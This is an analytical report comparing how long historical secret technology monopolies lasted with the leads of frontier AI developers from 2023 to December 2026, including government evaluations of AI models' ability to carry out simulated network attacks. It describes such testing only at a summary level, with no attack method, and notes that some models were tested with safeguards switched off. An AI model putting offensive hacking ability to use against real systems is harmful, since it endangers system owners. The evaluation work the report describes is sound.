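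The same problem affects the article's claim that copying saved China little time or money. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to entering service. If China began far behind and took no longer than the leader, it may have gained a great deal from foreign knowledge. The article also puts China's saving on each aircraft at 14 to 20 per cent, but its own figures of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 give 16 to 30 per cent.

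Some political scientists object that a determined government can master any technology if it spends enough. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli answered that China had worked on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not identify. This is the Gillis' best evidence, because China clearly wanted the engines and had the money.

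### What espionage supplied

Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the B-2's propulsion system at Northrop, was a spy who could pass on practical experience as well as documents. An American jury convicted him in 2010 of helping China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect by its heat, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His expertise went into one component and was not enough for a whole aircraft, which supports the Gillis' point that no single engineer knows enough to build one.

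Hacking produced far more material. According to Gillis, Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. In 2012 the deputy manager of the F-35 programme said the computer system that tracked the aircraft's parts and maintenance had serious security weaknesses. Warrior Maven's *US F-35 F-22 vs China's J-30 J-111* quotes Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, who named the F-35 and F-22 among the aircraft whose data had been stolen. He said such espionage "reduces cost and accelerates the development of foreign weapon systems".

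No one has reliably shown how much time this saved. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) reports an estimate by Matt McInnis, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, that espionage and Russian help together cut China's technological gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. This personal estimate does not separate stolen information from what Russia sold openly. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes the improvement to both better factories and foreign technology, some of it stolen. This is compatible with the Gillis' theory, since they accept that stolen designs help a country whose industry can use them.

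China's second stealth fighter, the J-35, looks very like the F-35, but resemblance is weak evidence of theft. Rich used to say that pioneering aircraft often look alike because "the math is the same for everybody", and Lockheed's losing design for the B-2 closely resembled the one that Northrop built. The F-117 wreckage probably helped less than the computer files. It could provide samples of materials, but the aircraft was a 1970s design, and the fragments did not show how Lockheed had made them.

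### How good the foreign aircraft are

Specialists are less worried by the foreign fighters than the aircraft's outlines might suggest, because several features make them easier to detect by radar. Photographs of the T-50 showed its engine fan blades from the front, and its round exhausts lacked the saw-toothed edges that American designers use to scatter radar waves. The J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which help control the aircraft but increase its radar echo from the front. CSIS notes that Russia concentrates on reducing the echo from the front, which is cheaper and useful enough for a country defending its own territory.

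Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, goes further and suggests that neither country has true stealth aircraft. He argues that Russia and China cannot know whether their designs work, because they have no proven stealth aircraft or defences to test them against, while the United States has tested its own in war. Combat experience is valuable, but by the same argument Lockheed could not have known whether Have Blue worked, since nobody had a proven stealth aircraft when it was built. Lockheed relied on calculations and test ranges, and Gargagliano accepts that Russia and China can also measure radar cross-sections.

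Analysts also disagree about how much China's second place is worth. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis replied that this might mean little, because minor defects can give an aircraft away to a good radar. But the fourth-root rule suggests that a fighter with a cross-section only 100 times smaller than normal, instead of 10,000 times, would still cut a radar's range to about a third. It would be at a disadvantage against an F-22, but much harder to detect than an ordinary fighter.

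Governments keep the real radar cross-sections secret, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the matter. Published estimates for the B-2 once ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. Those two figures imply detection ranges that differ by a factor of nearly 50.

By June 2025 Russia had received just over 20 Su-57s, while China had perhaps 300 J-20s, more than the total number of F-22s. The United States had many more F-35s. China's engines remained a weakness. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) cites a US Air Force analyst who says that unreliable engines still limit how often the J-20 can fly. The Gillis were right about engines, the hardest component, but China has built a large stealth force without fully mastering them. In December 2024 people on the ground photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft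 in flight, neither of them an obvious copy of an American design. Removing the tail reduces the radar echo at a wider range of frequencies but makes an aircraft harder to control.

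## The durations compared, and what ended each monopoly

The monopolies described so far lasted between 3 and 34 years. Each duration runs from the holder's first working demonstration to a rival's. If no rival caught up, it runs to when the holder stopped work or lost its target. The secrets often lasted for quite different lengths of time than the monopolies.

| Case | Exclusive capability | Secret existence | Secret method | What ended exclusive capability |
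|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 12½ years (1932–1945), with gaps | Germany: never found out. Moscow: about 10 years. Public: about 41 years | More than 40 years | Germany surrendered |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years (1945–1949) | Moscow: none. Public: 3 weeks | Moscow: had the main design before the first test. Others: no clear end | A rival programme, helped by theft |
| Venona | 34 years (1946–1980) | Moscow: about 3 years at most. Public: until the 1980s, officially 49 years | Until the 1980s | The holder stopped work |
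| Public-key cryptography | 3 years (1973–1976) | 24 years | 3 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years (1974–1990) | At least 16 years | 16 years | Independent rediscovery |
| Stealth aircraft | 32 years (1977–2010) | Moscow: none. Public: under 3 years | Theory public from 1962, manufacturing skill never fully shared | Slow industrial imitation |

The columns differ most for public-key cryptography and stealth. GCHQ hid its invention for 24 years, but the same methods were publicly available for the last 21. The United States announced stealth in 1980 and remained the only country with stealth aircraft for another 29 years. Of the six cases, stealth has the second-longest period of exclusive capability but the second-shortest period in which the public did not know it existed.

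The main rival usually knew about a secret technology long before the public did. The Soviet government had heard of both the atomic project and the stealth programme before either had produced anything that worked. Germany's is the only clear case of a government never discovering a capability aimed at it.

### How the monopolies ended

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly with its own programme, helped by stolen information. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and a spy could describe the design in a few pages. Ord notes that scientists in many countries had understood beforehand how much such a weapon might matter. But of the countries shut out of the American project, only the Soviet Union committed itself fully in the 1940s, and it still needed four years to find the uranium and build the plants.

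Independent rediscovery ended both cryptographic monopolies. Each secret was an idea that needed almost no equipment, and neither holder revealed it by using it. GCHQ built nothing from its idea, and IBM published a cipher designed to resist differential cryptanalysis without explaining the design. IBM's lead lasted sixteen years and GCHQ's three, partly because few outsiders were working on codebreaking.

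The effect of an insider's betrayal depended on what the other side could do with the information. William Weisband probably told Moscow that the Americans were reading its current ciphers. Moscow only had to replace them, and the Americans lost access within months. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow equally valuable information, but the Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use the bomb design. Moscow could do nothing about the Venona telegrams, because the Americans already had copies.

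If the stealth monopoly has ended, slow industrial imitation ended it. CSET compares building stealth aircraft with building quiet submarines, where even a good design produces a noisy submarine if the shipyard's quality control is poor. The F-117's success over Baghdad in 1991 showed every air force what stealth could do, but not how to build the aircraft. A long lead may also mean that few others want the capability enough to pay for it. No other country has landed people on the Moon since the United States did in 1969, but for most of that time none was seriously trying.

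Codebreakers can also lose a capability because the target disappears, as happened to Ultra when Germany surrendered. Venona was a monopoly on a fixed archive of messages, and its 34 years mostly reflect how long the Americans thought the archive was worth studying.

Ideas did not consistently spread faster than industrial skills. Differential cryptanalysis was an idea, but outsiders took four times as long to find it as the Soviet Union took to build an atomic industry. The durations fit better with how hard rivals were trying. Stalin made the bomb his government's first priority, and Diffie and Hellman were working on the problem that GCHQ had solved. By contrast, academic codebreaking was a small field, and neither Russia nor China put much effort into stealth until late in the period. This explanation is tentative, because rivals ended only four of the six monopolies and other explanations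 could fit those four cases too.

How long a capability stayed hidden also depended on whether its holder benefited from secrecy. Codebreakers had to hide their success, but governments had a reason to reveal their weapons. CSET quotes President Reagan's science adviser as saying "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. It was therefore partly by choice that governments kept the existence of the bomb and stealth secret only briefly.

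### Bostrom's technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at a different set of leads to judge how far ahead of its rivals the first project to build superhuman AI might be. He lists six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The last column below, also from his figures, gives the third country to reach each capability.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
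|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
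| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

The median gap is 20 months. Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects, but concedes that they are often "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

The length of the American monopoly on the fusion bomb depends on which Soviet test is counted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one that got most of its power from fusion in 1955. Bostrom measures from the first American test to the later Soviet one and gets 36 months, while Brow measures to the earlier one and gets nine. Using Brow's figure lowers the median of Bostrom's six gaps from 20 months to six and a half.

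Measuring to the third country instead of the second makes a much larger difference. The median becomes eight and a half years, and the gap for human spaceflight grows from one month to 42 years. The superpowers succeeded close together because both were already spending heavily on the same technologies.

This also explains why Bostrom's gaps are so much shorter than most of the secret monopolies. His list measures the time between two determined competitors, while the secret monopolies include long periods when nobody else was competing. The fission bomb is the only case on both lists. Its four-year lead is the second longest on Bostrom's list and the second shortest among the secret monopolies.

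Bostrom also considers how the number of competitors affects the gap between the first two to finish. If finishing dates follow a normal distribution, the gap shrinks only slowly as the number of competitors grows. With a standard deviation of three years, the expected gap is about 3.4 years with two competitors, 1.6 with ten and 1.1 with a hundred. Bostrom thinks most such races have only a handful of serious competitors, so a lead of a year or more could arise by chance even if nobody kept secrets.

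Bostrom argues that leads have become shorter over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. In one story, which he suspects is too good to be true, a Japanese expedition ended the monopoly around AD 300 by taking silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft. European makers mastered porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Ideas and people travel faster now, but the monopoly on stealth lasted 32 years, so the trend may not hold for products that are very hard to manufacture.

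### Radar and Brow's method

Brow compared radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four points: the political situation, each country's scientific and industrial resources, security, and how well the holder fitted the technology into its strategy. Brow ranks the political situation and the fit with strategy above the other two.

Radar shows the importance of strategy. Britain and Germany both developed it in the 1930s, and the German sets were smaller and more accurate. But Britain connected its cruder stations, known as Chain Home, to a central command that told fighter pilots when and where to take off. German listeners detected the stations' 12-metre radio waves but did not believe anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar.

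Brow credits Britain with an advantage of about nine months in 1940, though historians usually date the Battle of Britain, fought that year, to less than four months. Under the definition used for the other monopolies, the British lead was zero because Germany had radar too. Averaging Brow's three durations would mean little because they measure different things: nine months for an advantage in using radar, four years for exclusive possession of the bomb, and about 17 years for the usefulness of stealth against strong opponents.

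Brow compared countries' resources with an index of their shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. The index was a poor guide to who would lead. Germany's share in 1940 was 17 per cent and Britain's was 9, yet Brow gives Britain the advantage in radar. In the 1980s the Soviet share was 16 to 17 per cent and the American share 12 to 13, but only the United States had stealth aircraft. Steel and manpower are poor evidence of whether a country can build a particular machine, or wants to. Brow's answer to how long an advantage lasts is "it depends", which Brow calls unsatisfying.

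### How much one definition changes the median

The same problem affects the six secret monopolies. The table below shows the median duration after changing one or two definitions, with each duration rounded to whole years.

| Definition | Durations in years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive capability, as in the first table | 3, 4, 12, 16, 32, 34 | 14 |
| Venona ends when Moscow learns of it | 3, 3, 4, 12, 16, 32 | 8 |
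| The same, and Enigma starts with the British break in 1940 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 16, 32 | 4.5 |
| Stealth runs from the mid-1980s to 2002, as in Brow | 3, 4, 12, 16, 17, 34 | 14 |
| Only monopolies that a rival ended | 3, 4, 16, 32 | 10 |
| Time until the public knew | 0, 3, 16, 24, 41, 49 | 20 |

With so few cases, one judgement about dates can change the median greatly. A different end date for Venona alone cuts it from 14 years to 8, and a later start for Enigma brings it below 5. Both changes are defensible. Venona stopped being secret from its target when Moscow discovered it, and Britain did not share in reading Enigma until 1940. But nearly halving the figure for stealth has no effect, because the median depends only on the middle of the list.

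The figures for Enigma and Venona are also minimums, since no rival ended either monopoly. Statisticians often handle such durations with the Kaplan–Meier method. It takes the known endings in order and, at each one, multiplies by the share of the remaining monopolies that survived it. Six monopolies were still running when public-key cryptography ended at three years, and five when the bomb's ended at four. Enigma then leaves the count at 12 years without counting as an ending, so three remained when differential cryptanalysis ended at 16. The estimated share lasting beyond 16 years is

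5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 44 per cent

The share first falls below half at 16 years, so that is the estimated median. The method handles unfinished durations properly but cannot correct for a poor choice of cases.

### Secrets missing from the list

These cases are famous, so they are unlikely to be a representative sample. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people remember the nuclear race because the bomb is a "binary technology", which a country either has or lacks. The post's point also applies to measuring leads, because a first nuclear test has an exact date, while most technologies improve gradually and leave no clear moment when a rival catches up.

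This comparison omits secrets that nobody has revealed. By 1970 three of the six monopolies had begun, but the general public knew only about the bomb monopoly, which lasted four years. A list compiled that year would have missed Enigma and Venona, which both lasted much longer. Any list probably leaves out some of the longest secrets for the same reason. All six holders were Western governments that eventually released some of their files or let participants talk, so a successful Soviet monopoly could easily be absent.

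Short-lived secrets are also easy to overlook, which biases the sample the other way. German codebreakers read the cipher of the American attaché in Cairo for about six months in 1942, and the Allied convoy cipher for roughly a year and a half until the Admiralty replaced it in 1943. Adding these two less famous monopolies to the six would lower the median duration from 14 years to 8.

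## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted, 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023, the best open-weight AI models have usually trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months, while leads between the closed companies have often lasted only weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the longest lead in these measurements, staying ahead of every open-weight model for about 14 months. The shortest of the secret monopolies, GCHQ's on public-key cryptography, lasted three years, more than twice as long.

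### How analysts count the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a lead by taking a follower's score and finding the date when a leader first reached it. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

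On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka put the gap at 93 days, up from 64, because another 29 days had passed. The 64-day figure is the time the follower took to catch up, which is how this report has measured the older monopolies. The 93-day figure is how far behind someone relying on open-weight models was on that day, and it grows until a better open-weight model appears.

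Analysts also have to decide how close counts as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average gap was four months by this test, and six months if the open-weight model's own score had to be higher than the closed model's.

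Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. The difference is well within the margin of error, since the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 alone was 148 to 159. But the Soviet Union would not have ended the American atomic monopoly by nearly building a bomb, so the six-month figure is the better one to compare with the older cases.

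### General ability

The main estimates of how long leads in general ability have lasted are fairly close. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, made its own estimate for *The state of open source AI* (2026).

| Source | Period or date | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight models | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter rule |
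| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length had been doubling every 5.5 months. A lead of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models could handle tasks

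2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models could.

The gap varied widely around these averages. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind on the day it came out. The two indexes combine different tests and define a match differently. Epoch AI treated Llama's 128 points as level with Claude's 130 because the difference was not statistically significant, whereas Raschka looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high. Together, these differences changed the estimate by more than two months. The rise in Epoch AI's average from three and a half months to four is much smaller than that, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two studies, so the rise is weak evidence that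 the leaders were pulling away.

There is also no good evidence that the gap is about to close. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date, but used a different Artificial Analysis index. The forecast was more accurate on the main index, where Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot announced it, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

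### Cybersecurity

Governments have paid most attention to leads in hacking ability, because a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get equally good models without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with short tasks that each need a particular skill and with simulated attacks on computer networks. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", capturing a corporate network takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. The network has no active defenders, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

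In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The gap was larger in simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulations. It also could not tell whether the models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or because they struggle to carry out any long plan.

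AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by this measure open-weight models had gained ground. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026. That month, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

The next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave an early indication of how followers would cope with those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it within a week of its release on 16 July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, models tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

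The two institutes called this performance significantly below the frontier but did not estimate the gap in months. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had averaged 16 steps in the same simulation, and the first model to exceed 17 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. These results put Kimi K3 roughly three to five and a half months behind. A model can score far below the leader but be only a few months behind if the leader has just improved very quickly.

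In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Its figure of six to seven months is not directly comparable with AISI's four to seven, although it looks worse for followers. AISI compared release dates, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's gap as counting back from October. GLM-5.3 was available as an open-weight model by mid-September at the latest, so at least a month of the gap had built up after its release.

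### Leads between closed rivals

The leader's closest competitor is usually another closed company. The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how quickly the top place changed hands. In the table, each lead runs from the release of the highest-scoring model until another company released a model that scored at least as high.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
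| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None by 28 May | At least 84 days |

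The median lead lasted about 40 days, a third of the four months by which open-weight models trailed in early 2026. This probably overstates how far apart the companies were, because most of the leads in the table are only one or two points on an index where a single model's plausible range spans about ten.

The competition stayed close in the autumn. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

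### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest recent case to a withheld capability is Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Unlike Ultra, the model was publicly known from the start, but Anthropic withheld the method and most of the access.

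AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. By the end of the month AISI had found that it performed at a similar level to Anthropic's model, and it too completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's lead therefore seemed to have lasted little more than two weeks.

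In May, however, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic stayed ahead throughout, although it seemed to have fallen level and then pulled ahead again. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the first tests had used an earlier internal version, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one on 7 April. GPT-5.5 had matched only the earlier version.

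Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests to estimate the size of the jump. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Epoch compared each model with the trend rather than with the other model, but the difference between the two estimates suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI by roughly four months. Because the ranges overlap, the lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about a year.

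Mythos Preview's advance was clearest in turning known flaws into working attacks. Whether it was much better at finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is very heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

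Anthropic's lead in general ability may have been small. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful.

The end of Anthropic's lead over other closed companies is hard to date. According to CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones" by 12 August, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. That matches the stronger version of Mythos Preview, but some of the four may have been Anthropic's own later models.

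The dates for open-weight models are clearer. Kimi K3, which came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, completed the simulation in one of ten attempts. On 29 September, less than six months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and named Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to stress the danger of a rival's open release, so the scores are worth checking.

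They are mixed. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, a modestly better successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest score the test allows. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos on the two harder tests. It could complete the same kinds of tasks, but considerably less often.

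### What the figures miss

All these measurements date a capability from a model's release or announcement, although the developer had it earlier. Anthropic evidently had a version of Mythos Preview as good as GPT-5.5 before 7 April. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the real gap, because leading companies do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition.

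Followers also delay releasing their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. A gap measured to the later open release includes that delay, so it overstates how long Z.ai needed to catch up. Nobody outside the companies knows whether leaders or followers wait longer on average.

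The choice of tests can also make followers seem closer to the leader than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising their public scores. When the best scores on a test are near the maximum, as they were on CyberGym, a follower can match the score of a leader that is still much better. A comment on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* says that a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 only matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old, on METR's test. That gap is about twice the average on general indexes, though a comment is a weak source. AISI's results are somewhat biased in the other direction, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

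Leading developers also restrict what their released models will do, especially in hacking. For the joint assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' capabilities. With the safeguards on, the American models would have given a member of the public less help, and a smaller advantage over someone using Kimi K3.

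General indexes sometimes understate a lead. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as customers receive them, with fallbacks that may send some requests to another model. A follower that matches such a score has caught up with the restricted product, but the underlying model may still be ahead.

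## What the historical cases do and do not imply for AI leads

Each way rivals ended the older monopolies has a counterpart in AI, and most of these counterparts work faster. AI leads also face two risks with no close precedent. A follower can question a released model millions of times and learn from the answers, and a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product rather than a design for it. The leaders' main protection is their much larger supply of computer chips.

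### Rediscovery and release

AI companies reproduce each other's results quickly because they work on the same problems with similar equipment and largely the same published research. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning and did not publish the training method. Google released a reasoning model in December, and on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both presented strong ones. DeepSeek also published its training method. It had a model attempt problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers.

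The same thing happened that summer with unreleased models. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google announced the same score for its own model two days later, far too soon for Google to have copied OpenAI's model.

A release also shows rivals that a capability is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did. The effect is usually smaller in AI, because the main competitors were already spending heavily and mostly learn which approach to fund. But a striking release can still alarm a rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote in response to Claude Mythos Preview that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side suddenly mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

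### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In its essay three months later, Anthropic said Chinese models were close behind because of talent, evasion of export controls and distillation.

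Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much anyone learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain a frontier model. Its researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that they had not deliberately distilled OpenAI's models, though the web pages they trained on contained many answers those models had generated. Distillation probably shortens leads, but it cannot begin until the follower has access to the stronger model, so a company that relied on it alone would stay behind.

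### Theft and departing staff

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in its data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. As with Noshir Gowadia and the B-2, the documents covered part of a very large system, and any recipient would still have had to build that system.

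Stolen weights would be much more useful. A thief could copy them perfectly and would need only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than training it requires. But the thief would not learn from the weights how to train the next model, much as Moscow did not learn how to break Enigma from stolen Ultra decrypts. The thief's advantage would fade as newer models surpassed the stolen one, unless the stolen model was good enough to help design its own successor.

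Staff can legally take much of what they know to a competitor. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. In July 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Companies can sue over specific secrets, but these cases are hard to win. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed the first complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself did anything wrong.

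AI researchers who change employers can often apply what they know sooner than the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos, because the new employer usually has a data centre running already, while Britain still had to build plants to produce fissile material.

### Computing power and uranium

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Developers need them in large quantities, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. Anthropic cites a forecast that China's Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

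General Groves had similarly impressive figures for uranium in 1945, but the Soviet Union found enough ore within about three years. China will probably find it harder to replace American chips. Many countries have uranium ore, and Stalin could send prisoners to dig it. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the circuits of the best chips, and it also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips use.

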